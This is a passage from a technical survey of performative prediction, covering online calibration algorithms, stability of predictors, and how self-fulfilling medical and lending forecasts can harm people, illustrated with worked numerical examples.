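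The same proof works for any finite collection C of tests that are continuous in the forecast and take values between −1 and 1. The kernel is then the sum of c(x, p)c(x′, p′) over all tests c in C, and no running total exceeds √(|C|T), where |C| is the number of tests. This limit is called the regret bound.

The bank in the loan example can use K29 to find its fixed point without knowing g. Suppose each round is a large group of new borrowers and y is the group's default rate, which K29 can handle because it allows any outcome between 0 and 1. With the kernel 1 + pp′, the first nine forecasts are 1, 0, 0, 0.33, 0.46, 0.34, 0.46, 0.35 and 0.45, and later ones keep approaching 0.4. Learning this way hurts the first borrowers, 70% of whom default after receiving a forecast of 1.

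Two tests are enough here because the default rate is linear in the forecast p. The default rate minus the forecast is 0.2 − 0.5p. If this gap averages zero, the average forecast is 0.4. If the gap multiplied by p also averages zero, the average of p² is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The variance of the forecasts is then 0.16 − 0.4² = 0, so in the long run nearly all of them must be close to 0.4.

### Turning the rounds into one predictor

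K29 updates its forecasting rule after every outcome, but a bank may want one predictor that it can keep using. Perdomo constructs one by running the algorithm on n cases and saving the rule from each round. For each new person, the bank then picks one of the n saved rules at random and publishes the forecast that it gives. With probability at least 1 − δ, this randomised predictor satisfies

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ R(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n)

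for every test c in the collection, where R(n) is the regret bound after n rounds and the logarithms are natural.

The predictor's expected error on a test is the average of the expected errors of the n saved rules. Each round supplied one actual error for its rule. Given the earlier rounds, the actual error equals the expected error on average, so by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality the differences between them rarely add up to more than a few multiples of √n. The regret bound limits the sum of the actual errors, so the average expected error must be small too. The term log|C| appears because this has to hold for all the tests at once.

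For K29 with 100 tests, R(n)/n is 10/√n. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term is 11.03/√n. The total falls to 0.05 after about 177,000 rounds. Halving the total requires four times as many rounds. The inequality in Perdomo's proof is slightly tighter than the one in his theorem and would reduce the 177,000 rounds to about 132,000.

A tolerance of 0.05 guarantees little for small groups because it applies to an average over everyone. If a group contains a tenth of the applicants, the bank's forecasts for the group could be wrong by 0.5 on average and add only 0.05 to the overall average. To guarantee an average error of at most 0.05 within that group, the bank needs a tolerance of 0.005, which takes about 17.7 million rounds. These are worst-case figures, and the bank may do much better. It can monitor the running totals, so it needn't rely on the regret bound for rounds it has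 already completed.

Waiting for outcomes may be a bigger obstacle than the number of cases. K29 needs the outcome of one round before it makes the next forecast. A video platform learns within minutes whether someone watched a recommended video, so it could complete 177,000 rounds quickly. A bank that makes one-year loans can complete only one round a year, however many borrowers it has.

### Why this calibration implies stability

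Perdomo also proves that a performatively multicalibrated predictor is stable under squared error. Let H be a set of alternative models, where h(x) is model h's forecast for someone with features x. Suppose outcomes are yes or no, and the predictor has tolerance ε on the test p − ½ and on the test h(x) − ½ for every h in H. Then, on the data the predictor produces, no model in H has a squared error more than 4ε below the predictor's.

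If a predictor passes the tests, replacing the real outcomes with coin flips whose probabilities are the published forecasts barely changes the squared error of the predictor or of any model in H. With the coin flips, the published forecast is the true probability, so no alternative can have a lower expected error. Therefore, no model in H can have a much lower expected error than the predictor on the real outcomes.

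A line of algebra gives the same result. For any alternative forecast h,

(h − y)² − (p − y)² = (h − p)² + 2(h − p)(p − y).

The term (h − p)² is never negative. The average of the last term equals 2E[(h − ½)(p − y)] − 2E[(p − ½)(p − y)]. Each expectation is at most ε in absolute value, so their combined contribution is at least −4ε. With perfect calibration this contribution is zero, so no model in H does better than the predictor.

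The theorem guarantees little unless ε is very small. Its tests take values between −½ and ½, so 177,000 rounds with 100 tests would reduce ε to 0.025. An alternative could still improve the squared error by up to 0.1, although the correct loan forecast has an error of only 0.24. Reducing the possible improvement to 0.01 takes a hundred times as many rounds.

Perdomo concludes that online calibration naturally leads to stability but not to optimality. The algorithm compares each forecast with the outcome that followed it, but does not check whether another forecast would have produced a better or more predictable outcome.

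### Limits on the tests and on the world

K29 requires every test to be continuous in the forecast. A test that is 1 when the forecast is exactly 0.3 and 0 otherwise isn't continuous, so the forecaster can replace it with one that is 1 at 0.3 and slopes down to 0 at 0.29 and 0.31. The regret bound stays the same no matter how steep the slopes are, but a finite collection of such tests can't distinguish forecasts that are arbitrarily close together.

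This hardly matters when the response is continuous, because nearby forecasts produce nearly the same outcomes, but it does matter when an institution acts on a cut-off. Vovk and colleagues note that, with a threshold like the one in the Covid example, the forecasts approach 0.5, and an observer who reads them with limited precision cannot detect that each one is wrong. Perdomo's result goes beyond the 1954 proofs mainly by allowing jumps in the response, but its guarantee about an individual forecast is weakest near a jump.

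The cases must also recur. The randomised predictor works for new people because they come from the same population as the earlier ones and respond to predictions in the same way. A forecaster who wants to be calibrated on presidential elections gets one case every four years, and voters may react differently to the forecast each time.

Features that change in response to forecasts are a problem for the saved predictor, but not for the running algorithm. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024), on a related online method, points out that both features and outcomes may depend on the forecaster's predictions. K29's running totals likewise stay small even if loan applicants change their payment habits to get better forecasts. But the theorem about the saved predictor assumes a fixed distribution of features. If the bank stops updating and applicants adapt to its new predictor, the mix of applicants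 may differ from the one in the bank's records.

The saved predictor also requires that one person's forecast not affect another's outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes ways this can fail, such as when a person's outcome depends on the average forecast in the population or on how their forecast compares with their peers'. For example, if a school gives its few tutors to the pupils with the highest predicted risk, one pupil's forecast can affect whether another gets a tutor. If the school forecasts for one pupil at a time and sees each outcome before the next forecast, the regret bound still holds, because it covers opponents who let earlier forecasts influence later outcomes. But schools usually issue all their forecasts together and learn the outcomes years later.

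When forecasts interact like this, the forecaster has to choose many numbers at once. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends K29 to forecasts made up of several numbers, but halving an interval no longer finds the answer in that case. If each person instead responds only to their own forecast, the algorithm needs to search only along a line. This partly explains why Perdomo's method is fast, even though Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a single stable model can be very hard.

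### Extensions and a reply from 2026

Farina and Perdomo remove several of these restrictions, but their guarantee is weaker. Their theorem on no-regret algorithms covers features that react and multiple forecasters who influence the same outcomes. For example, the recommendations of competing navigation apps jointly determine how long a drive takes. If every app uses a no-regret algorithm, the mixture of their past models is stable for each of them. Earlier results required the forecasters' combined influence to be small, a condition that is harder to meet as more forecasters join. Another version of the theorem covers settings such as music platforms, where listeners' tastes may depend on every playlist a platform has recommended.

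But a stable mixture can be badly calibrated. Suppose the bank with g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p forecasts 1 for a random 40% of applicants and 0 for the rest. Its average squared error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24. The overall default rate is 40%, so the best single forecast on these records is 0.4, which also has an error of 0.24. The mixture is therefore stable. Yet 20% of the applicants with a forecast of 0 default, and 30% of those with a forecast of 1 do not. Performative multicalibration with the test c = p rules out this mixture.

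Other recent work improves online calibration, but usually against an opponent who must choose the outcome without seeing the forecast. In *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026), the opponent may know the probability that the forecaster will choose each number, but not the number drawn. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) likewise doesn't allow the current outcome to depend on the current forecast. A forecaster can't simply replace K29 with a method designed for such opponents, because borrowers and depositors respond to the number they see.

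When calibration must hold at each exact forecast in every group, the error of the best general methods after T rounds shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3). Halving the error then takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for K29 with a fixed set of continuous tests. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* presents an algorithm that does better when the data are easier than the worst case. Data from a fixed response function might well be easier in this way, but the forecaster would need a version of the algorithm that works when people see the forecast.

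In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study prediction sets, which list the outcomes that remain plausible and should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A set that lists every outcome always contains the true one but is useless. They prove that when feedback is strong enough, no method can guarantee both the chosen probability and a useful set at the stable forecast. They argue that this is compatible with Perdomo's result, which doesn't imply that useful statements about uncertainty are always possible under feedback, because calibrated probabilities need not rule out any outcome. A correct forecast of 0.5, for instance, leaves both "yes" and "no" plausible.

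Their proof also shows how little approximate calibration may reveal about the location of a fixed point. It compares two response functions, which for one choice of numbers are

g₁(p) = the smaller of p + 0.01 and 0.99, and g₂(p) = the larger of p − 0.01 and 0.01.

The only correct forecast is 0.99 under g₁ and 0.01 under g₂. Yet under either function, every forecast is within 0.01 of the probability it produces. A forecaster with a tolerance of 0.05 would therefore pass every test with any forecast, and would need a very large number of cases to learn whether the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible at the fixed point.

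## Why a calibrated and stable forecast can do harm

A forecast can be calibrated on the outcomes it produces and remain unchanged however often it is retrained, yet still be bad to use. It may give readers almost no information about who will have the event. It may also lead them to act in ways that leave people worse off. These failures need different remedies, because a more accurate forecast is sometimes more harmful than a less accurate one.

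### Calibrated, but as inaccurate as possible

Perdomo closes his 2025 paper with an example of poor prediction. The true probability is always close to the published forecast, but never equal to it:

g(p) = p + 0.01 for p up to 0.5, and g(p) = p − 0.01 for p above 0.5.

No forecast is a fixed point, so the forecaster tosses a coin and publishes either 0.5 or a slightly higher number, 0.5 + a. The event happens a little too often after the lower forecast and a little too rarely after the higher one. For a test c, the average of c(p)(y − p) is therefore

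0.005 × [c(0.5) − c(0.5 + a)].

If c is continuous, this shrinks to zero as a does. The forecaster can therefore pass any finite collection of continuous tests, within any tolerance, by choosing a small enough a. Yet the average squared error is about 0.25, the same as someone who knew nothing would get by always forecasting 0.5.

A forecaster who always published 0 would have a squared error of only 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time, and always publishing 1 would do equally well. The calibrated mixture does at least as badly as almost every other forecast, since the highest possible error is 0.2501, at forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic showed in 2021 that a stable model can have the highest possible performative risk. The new example shows that passing a long list of calibration tests doesn't prevent this.

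Ordinary retraining leads to the same result. An analyst who starts with a forecast of 0 sees the event happen 1% of the time and changes the forecast to 0.01. The event then happens 2% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.02. After 50 rounds the forecast reaches 0.5, and from then on it alternates between 0.5 and 0.51. Each round corrects an error of one percentage point, but over the first 50 rounds the squared error grows from 0.01 to about 0.25.

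The mixture is not quite calibrated at each exact number, but exact calibration would not guarantee a lower error. In the loan example with g(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the calibrated forecast of 0.5 had the highest error.

A lower error does not always help people either. If the event is recovery from an illness, forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same low error, but the patients recover only if the forecast is 1.

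### Withholding treatment from the patients it helps

Depending on the treatment, doctors may favor patients with a poor predicted outcome or a good one. They prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high risk of a heart attack. But when a treatment is scarce or hard on the patient, they may reserve it for people with a good prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which helps doctors avoid overtreating patients who seem likely to do badly regardless of treatment.

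The main example is hypothetical. A cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects, and decides to keep treating only the patients with the longest expected survival. Researchers use its old records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited.

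An invented example illustrates how the usual measures would change. Half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 50% of them survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The centre used to treat everyone, so the model correctly forecasts a survival probability of 0.6 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. The centre now treats only patients with a forecast above 0.55, so patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive radiotherapy. Their survival rate falls to 20%, and 150 fewer of every 1,000 patients survive.

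The AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.71 because the two groups are now easier to tell apart. The model's squared error stays at 0.245 because a forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 whether the patient lives or dies. Only poor calibration shows the problem, as just 20% of the patients with a forecast of 0.5 survive.

Routine retraining then removes the warning. The new model forecasts 0.6 and 0.2, which are exactly right. The centre still treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, so further retraining changes nothing. The model is now calibrated and stable, and its squared error has fallen to 0.20.

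The next table compares four policies, each with a model calibrated on the outcomes of that policy.

| Patients treated | Survivors per 1,000 | AUC | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 550 | 0.55 | 0.245 |
| Slow-growing tumours only | 400 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Fast-growing tumours only | 550 | 0.55 | 0.245 |
| No one | 400 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The centre could have treated only fast-growing tumours, which would have halved the number of treatments without reducing the number of survivors. Its actual policy puts 500 patients through radiotherapy and saves no more lives than treating no one would, yet it does better on both accuracy measures.

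Some thresholds allow two calibrated and stable models. Suppose the centre treats everyone with a forecast above 0.4. For patients with fast-growing tumours, g(p) is then 0.5 for forecasts above 0.4 and 0.2 for the rest, so 0.5 and 0.2 are both fixed points. Which model the centre gets depends on its past practice. If it used to treat everyone, its records yield a forecast of 0.5 for these patients and it keeps treating everyone. If it used to leave these patients untreated, the forecast is 0.2 and they remain untreated.

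Both models are stable at any threshold from 0.2 to just below 0.5. An analyst who chose between them by squared error or AUC would pick the one whose use causes 150 deaths. That model is also performatively optimal under squared error, so searching for lower error, which would have helped Perdomo's forecaster, leads to the worse outcome here.

### What a rising or falling AUC means

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when such harm can occur in a simple setting. One feature splits the patients into two groups. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. A model is harmful if using it makes outcomes worse for either group. Only one group's treatment changes, so a harmful model also makes outcomes worse on average.

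They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall after deployment. They prove that the AUC never falls if the treatment does not lower the probability of the predicted outcome in either group, and always falls if the treatment lowers it in both. So if a treatment helps everyone and doctors reserve it for patients with good predicted survival, the AUC cannot fall.

The condition for harm is more obvious. Using the model harms a group only if doctors take away a treatment that was helping the group or start giving one that hurts it. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on past records. A hospital can therefore validate a model on old data from many other hospitals and still not know whether using it will help.

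The proof depends on the gap in outcomes between the two groups. The AUC rises when the new treatment policy widens this gap and falls when the policy narrows it. Whether a rise or fall in AUC reflects benefit or harm depends on which group received the new policy.

| Doctors predict | Past practice | What changes | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, and treat the best prognoses | Treat everyone | Patients with poor prognoses lose treatment | Harm | Benefit |
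| Survival, and treat the best prognoses | Treat no one | Patients with good prognoses gain treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attacks, and treat the highest risks | Treat everyone | Low-risk patients lose treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attacks, and treat the highest risks | Treat no one | High-risk patients gain treatment | Harm | Benefit |

Many preventive programmes belong in the last row. Suppose that, without treatment, half of a clinic's patients have a 0.3 risk of a heart attack and half have a 0.1 risk. If doctors treat the high-risk group and halve its risk, heart attacks fall from 200 to 125 per 1,000 patients, and the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A better drug that cut the high-risk group's risk to 0.05 would lower the AUC to 0.41, which is worse than random guessing. If a hospital withdrew models because their AUC had fallen, it would withdraw its most useful ones first.

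For this reason, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest re-examining studies that report a low AUC after deployment, such as a 2021 evaluation of a widely used sepsis model. But they accept that a low AUC may simply mean that a model works badly in new hospitals.

The table can be used without data on who benefits from the treatment, but its assumptions are strict. It does not apply when past treatment differed between the groups, as it did for pneumonia patients with asthma. A different mix of patients can also change the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only to judge models that hospitals have already introduced without proper evaluation.

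They also ran a simulation to see whether the AUC of a harmful model rises after deployment only under extreme conditions. They calculated the AUC before and after deployment for many combinations of baseline risks and treatment effects. Some harmful models had a higher AUC after deployment even when the treatment was beneficial on average and worked about equally well in both groups, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

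The tumour example gives a similar result if radiotherapy doubles everyone's odds of survival. Withholding it from patients with fast-growing tumours then reduces their survival from 50% to 33%, and the AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.63. The simulation shows that ordinary treatments can produce the problem, but it used no patient data, so it does not show how often they do.

### Calibration before and after deployment

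A hospital may check a model's calibration on past records and again once doctors are using the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can pass both checks only if it changed nothing that affects the outcome. For each group, either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment had no effect on the outcome.

Let q be a group's probability of the outcome under past practice. Calibration on the old records requires p = q, and calibration after deployment requires g(p) = p. Together these give g(q) = q, so introducing the model did not change the group's probability of the outcome.

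This is compatible with Perdomo's result that a forecaster can always achieve calibration, to within a chosen tolerance, however strongly forecasts affect outcomes. Perdomo's predictor has to match only the data from its own use, whereas the theorem on medical models concerns a single unchanged model that must also match the records from the old policy. The retrained tumour model's forecast of 0.2 matches the data from its own use, but 50% of the same kind of patients survived under the old policy.

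A model that stays calibrated can be useful for treatment decisions, so Van Amsterdam and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that it is not. If the centre had used the original forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 the other way round and stopped treating patients with a forecast above 0.55, only patients with slow-growing tumours would have lost radiotherapy. Survival would have remained at 60% and 50%, so the model would have stayed calibrated. Half the patients would also have avoided the side effects, which was the centre's aim.

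The theorem also relies on each group having its own forecast. If patients with the same forecast respond differently to treatment, benefits and harms can cancel out. Among patients with a 0.4 chance of survival, a new treatment might raise the chance to 0.5 for half of them and lower it to 0.3 for the others. The average would still be 0.4, so the forecast would remain calibrated.

Requiring a model to match its own outcomes can penalize helpful models. Suppose doctors in the heart-attack example treat everyone with a predicted risk above 0.2. Treatment lowers the high-risk patients' risk from 0.3 to 0.15. A retrained model forecasts 0.15 for them, so the doctors stop treating them and their risk returns to 0.3. The next model forecasts 0.3, and treatment resumes. Fybish and Susnjak list underestimated risk and oscillating models among the dangers of retraining.

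No single forecast is correct for these patients, because g is 0.3 for forecasts up to 0.2 and 0.15 for higher ones. Perdomo's method would still be approximately calibrated if it randomised between 0.2 and a number just above it. For the average risk to equal 0.2, a third of the high-risk patients must receive the lower number and go untreated. Out of 500 such patients, 100 would then have a heart attack, compared with 75 if doctors treated all of them.

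The harmful tumour model does not have this difficulty. Only a downward jump in survival can eliminate every fixed point, and in this model survival jumps upwards at the threshold because doctors reserve treatment for patients with good prognoses. A hospital that required only calibration could therefore find it easier to approve a rule that withholds an effective treatment than one that provides it.

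### Mistakes that leave no trace

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small difference in a forecast could become permanent. In its hypothetical example, a hospital offers ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model forecasts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient does not get ECMO and dies. After enough cases like this, a retrained model forecasts 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save such patients, but the hospital cannot learn this from its records because no such patients receive it.

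The central case in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) is a coma patient with a poor prognosis. Doctors withdraw life support, and the patient dies. If the patient would have died anyway, Mertens calls the prophecy operative, because it changed only how the patient died. If the patient would have recovered, he calls it transformative. Merton's 1948 definition covers only transformative cases, since it requires the belief to be false at first.

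Mertens wants the term to cover both because doctors usually cannot tell them apart. If doctors withdraw life support from 100 patients with a poor prognosis and all 100 die, the prognosis was right every time. The records would look the same whether 30 of these patients could have recovered or none could. Mertens therefore sees the loss of error signals as the main problem, since doctors who never learn of a mistake will repeat it. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* adds that people tend to trust a predictor with a long record of accuracy even when they cannot explain its success.

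Evidence that a forecast was wrong does not always disappear. Occasionally a patient starts breathing after doctors remove the ventilator, which shows that the prognosis was wrong. Errors in forecasts of low risk also tend to become apparent. Zezulka and Genin point out that if doctors sent pneumonia patients with asthma home because of a low predicted risk, the unexpected deaths would alert them.

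Courts face a version of the coma problem. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, in *Making a Murderer*, consider a defendant who goes to prison because a risk tool predicts reoffending, and who then reoffends mainly because of the time in prison. The prediction comes true, but the tool's measured performance does not show that acting on the prediction was the main cause of the reoffending.

Direct evidence that forecasts have harmed patients in this way is limited. Balcarcel and colleagues rely on illustrations, as van Amsterdam and colleagues do. Fybish and Susnjak cite medical research in which self-fulfilling predictions in resuscitation decisions affected survival. There is also experimental evidence that predictions change doctors' decisions, which is one step in the process.

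*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment on treatment decisions for acute respiratory failure. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see inaccurate AI predictions. These clinicians chose the right treatment 50% of the time (95% confidence interval 36% to 65%), significantly less often than clinicians without AI. The system withheld the inaccurate predictions from another 134 clinicians, and accuracy recovered only partly, to 55% (40% to 69%). Withholding predictions also increased the number of cases that clinicians missed. The experiment measured decisions rather than survival, but it suggests that both showing and withholding a forecast can affect treatment.

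### Trials, monitoring and their limits

A cluster randomised trial is the most reliable way to find out whether a model helps patients. Researchers randomly choose some hospitals or care teams to receive the model, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients at the other hospitals or teams. They randomise whole teams because a doctor who has used the model for one patient may treat the next one differently even without it. The trials of school early-warning systems used the same design.

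Such a trial would quickly reveal the tumour model's harm. It would need about 170 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 55% to 40%, if patients' outcomes were independent. Patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, which might double this to 340. Detecting a fall of only 2 percentage points would take about 19,000 patients in each arm under the same assumptions, including the doubling.

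Balcarcel and colleagues call randomised trials the gold standard but consider them impractical for models that change continually. A trial can take years, and by its end the treatments, the patients or the model may have changed. Results from one group of hospitals may not apply to another. Some trials would also be unethical. Fybish and Susnjak raise the same ethical concern about smaller hold-out groups. Researchers use these groups to collect data that the model has not affected, but some patients in them go without a treatment that the model recommends.

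Without a trial, researchers have to work from ordinary hospital records. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) warns against treating installing a model as the same as using it. A clinician first has to consider the recommendation and may then follow or change it, and the patient may not receive the intended treatment. Researchers can often reconstruct what the model would have predicted, but this does not show whether the clinician saw the prediction.

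Installing a model can have a much smaller effect than following its advice. If doctors consulted the tumour model for only 40% of patients and followed it each time, survival among those with fast-growing tumours would fall from 50% to 38%. If the hospital later made the model compulsory, so that doctors followed its advice for every patient, survival in this group would fall to 20%.

Hospitals can also monitor treatments and outcomes alongside accuracy. In the tumour example, they would see at once that the share of fast-growing tumours receiving radiotherapy had dropped from 100% to zero and that survival had fallen by 30 percentage points. The effect would usually be harder to see, because other policies change at the same time and survival may already be rising or falling. Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend recording how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If clinicians follow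 the advice closely and the predicted kidney injuries then don't occur, the apparent errors may mean that the advice worked.

Official guidance has paid more attention to accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed principles and recommendations from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency, and found that the monitoring described in these documents focuses on predictive performance. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, does not require researchers to report how the treatments that follow a prediction might affect the model's performance.

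Both groups would prefer models that predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment. Such a model would have prevented the centre's mistake, but the centre could not have built one from its own records because it had treated everyone. Even when records include both treated and untreated patients, comparing them will give a biased result if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons that the records omit.

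### Who answers for a forecast's effects

Doctors who withdraw life support often know that the prognosis might be wrong. Mertens is therefore unconvinced, in the case of medicine, by the common view that self-fulfilling forecasts let people escape blame because those who act on them do not realise that they helped to bring about the outcome. Doctors may still reasonably act on an uncertain prognosis, since continuing treatment can place a heavy burden on the patient and use resources that others need.

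Mertens instead holds them responsible for how they learn. Someone who could not have known that a forecast was confirming itself is not to blame for trusting its record. Once they know, they can be at fault if they still count each death as evidence that the forecasts are good. Mertens compares this to unconscious bias, which people may not be to blame for having but can be blamed for doing nothing about.

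Individual doctors would struggle to do what this argument requires, because they cannot run a trial or see what happened to similar patients elsewhere. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) assign new responsibilities to developers, regulators, policymakers and the organisations that deploy the models. In the tumour example, the researchers built an accurate model and the doctors followed their centre's rule. The centre made the decisive choice when it turned a forecast of survival into a rule about treatment without asking who benefited from radiotherapy. It seems fair to hold the centre mainly responsible, though the researchers knew what the forecasts were for and could have raised the question.

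A forecaster who understood the problem might be tempted to solve it by lying. With the threshold at 0.55, a forecast of 0.56 for fast-growing tumours would lead the centre to treat them, and 50% of these patients would survive. Although the forecast of 0.56 would be false, 150 more people in every 1,000 would survive than with the correct forecast of 0.2.

Zezulka and Genin reject both options. They argue that a forecast chosen only to come true can defeat the purpose of the decision it informs, and that a forecast chosen for its consequences reflects the forecaster's values, so it cannot help people who disagree about values settle their differences. In their job-training example, one side wants to help the jobseekers at highest risk, and the other wants to spend the money where it does the most good. If training works better for high-risk jobseekers, as the Swiss records suggest, the same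 policy could satisfy both sides. But the two sides could not learn this from a forecast of who will stay unemployed, however accurate it is.

The cancer centre's doctors might disagree in a similar way, with some wanting to maximise survival and others wanting to spare patients the side effects. They would all agree to treat only fast-growing tumours if they knew how many patients survive with and without radiotherapy. They could not learn those survival rates from either the honest forecast of 0.2 or the false forecast of 0.56.

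## Forecasts for each possible action, and performative omniprediction

The doctors at the cancer centre needed two forecasts for each patient, one with radiotherapy and one without, but the model gave only one. A patient with a fast-growing tumour, for example, has a 0.5 chance of surviving six months with radiotherapy and a 0.2 chance without it. If the forecast affects survival only through the treatment, both numbers stay correct whatever the doctors decide, so the forecaster doesn't have to look for a fixed point. A set of forecasts like this, with one for each possible action, is called a conditional forecast. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the UN climate panel, which projects global temperatures under several scenarios of air pollution.

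In the loan example, suppose the bank adds one percentage point of interest for each 0.1 of forecast risk, and each added point raises the default rate by 5 percentage points. This gives the familiar response g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. An analyst could likewise report the default rate at each surcharge instead of a single forecast. The rate is 20% with no surcharge, 30% at two points and 40% at four. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest this kind of conditioning on the interest rate, but warn that it does not address applicants who change their payment habits to get a better score.

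A model trained on ordinary records averages the outcomes of different actions. Suppose pneumonia patients with asthma have a 5% risk of dying if treated in intensive care and a 30% risk if treated at home, and doctors have sent 95% of them to intensive care. The average risk in the records is then 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 6%. Zezulka and Genin point out that the sentence "this patient is low risk" can be read in several ways. The model supports only "low risk if you proceed as usual", but a doctor deciding whether to admit the patient will naturally take the sentence to mean "low risk whatever you do".

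### When a conditional forecast is correct

In the Covid example, any forecast that gave one probability of many cases was wrong, because the government ordered distancing whenever that probability exceeded 1/2. Boeken and colleagues replace this forecast with two, the probability of many cases without distancing and the probability with distancing. The government picks the action with the lower probability. The forecaster publishes 1 for no distancing and 0 for distancing, the government orders distancing, and few cases follow, as forecast.

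Only one of those numbers, the one for the action taken, can be checked against what happens. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right for every action that has some chance of being taken once the forecast is out, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the actions that have no chance of being taken. A forecaster who published 0.6 and 0 would also have prompted distancing, and would have been observationally correct but counterfactually wrong. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that conditional forecasts create a new incentive problem, since a forecaster may gain by misstating the number for an action that nobody then takes.

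The Covid forecast works because the probability of the outcome no longer depends on the forecast once the action is known, a property that Boeken and colleagues call forecast-invariance. The forecast for each action then has exactly one correct value. This also fixes the problem with retraining in the heart-attack example. Doctors there treated patients with a forecast above 0.2, which cut their risk from 0.3 to 0.15, so successive models alternated between those two forecasts. A model that forecasts 0.3 without treatment and 0.15 with it gives the doctors a reason to treat, and the next round of records confirms the second forecast. If the doctors now treat everyone in the group, the first forecast can't be checked against new records.

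Whether forecast-invariance holds depends on how the forecast can reach the outcome. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The condition that Boeken and colleagues need is d-separation, which means that knowing the action blocks every route between the forecast and the outcome. Their first theorem covers everything that could happen in a system with a given diagram:

- If the action d-separates the forecast from the outcome, every system that fits the diagram has a correct conditional forecast.
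- If it does not, at least one system that fits the diagram has no correct forecast, even for the actions people take.

In the second case, a particular system may still have a correct forecast, but the diagram alone can't guarantee one, so the forecaster must again ask whether the response is continuous.

### How the circle can return

The condition can fail if the forecast affects the outcome directly. Suppose a high forecast probability of a surge without a distancing order frightens people into staying at home before any order is given. If they do so whenever that forecast exceeds 1/2, and this prevents the surge, the forecast for "no order" has the same defect as the original single forecast. If they react gradually, so that a forecast of p leads to a surge with probability 1 − 0.5p, a forecast of 2/3 is correct, but the forecaster again has to know how people respond to the forecast.

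Zezulka and Genin can think of only two ways for this to happen when an official uses forecasts to allocate help. The forecast may change the treatment, as when doctors become complacent after hearing that a patient will do well in hospital. Or it may change the treatment's effect, as when a patient overhears the forecast and is too alarmed to respond well. They consider both unlikely if the person who allocates the treatment doesn't also deliver it, and if the forecasts stay private or are shared with suitable care. This describes an employment office that sends jobseekers to outside courses, but not a hospital where the same doctor admits and treats the patient.

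Navigation apps fail for another reason. They already give conditional forecasts, telling each driver how long the trip will take by each route. Suppose a country road takes 10 minutes when empty and one minute more for every 100 cars. If 1,000 drivers leaving a concert all read "10 minutes" and take that road, the trip lasts 20 minutes. The forecast accounts for each driver's own choice but not for the choices of the other 999, who read the same forecast.

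A hidden cause that affects both the action and the outcome also violates the condition. Suppose tutoring has no effect on graduation. Half of a school's pupils have keen parents, and 90% of these pupils graduate, compared with 50% of the others. Keen parents accept tutoring whatever the school forecasts, while the rest accept only if it forecasts that more than 80% of tutored pupils will graduate. If the forecast is above 80%, all pupils are tutored and 70% of them graduate. If it is 80% or less, only the pupils with keen parents are tutored, and 90% of them graduate. No forecast for tutored pupils is correct, even though the forecast affects only who gets tutored and not any pupil's chance of graduating.

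If the school can observe how keen the parents are, it can fix this by forecasting separately for each kind of family. It could also assign tutoring by lottery, so that who gets it doesn't depend on the parents.

### One model for many goals

Knowing the outcome under each action isn't enough to choose one, because the choice also depends on the decision maker's goals. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo ask whether one model can serve decision makers with different goals. They assume outcome performativity, which means the true probability of the outcome is a fixed function p*(x, d) of the decision d and the features x of the person it is about. They call this function Nature. If the decision is which forecast p to publish, p*(x, p) is the response function g(p) for people with features x.

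A loss ℓ(x, d, y) expresses a goal by putting a cost on each combination of person, decision and outcome. Given any model m(x, d) of Nature, the expected loss of decision d is

m(x, d) × ℓ(x, d, 1) + (1 − m(x, d)) × ℓ(x, d, 0).

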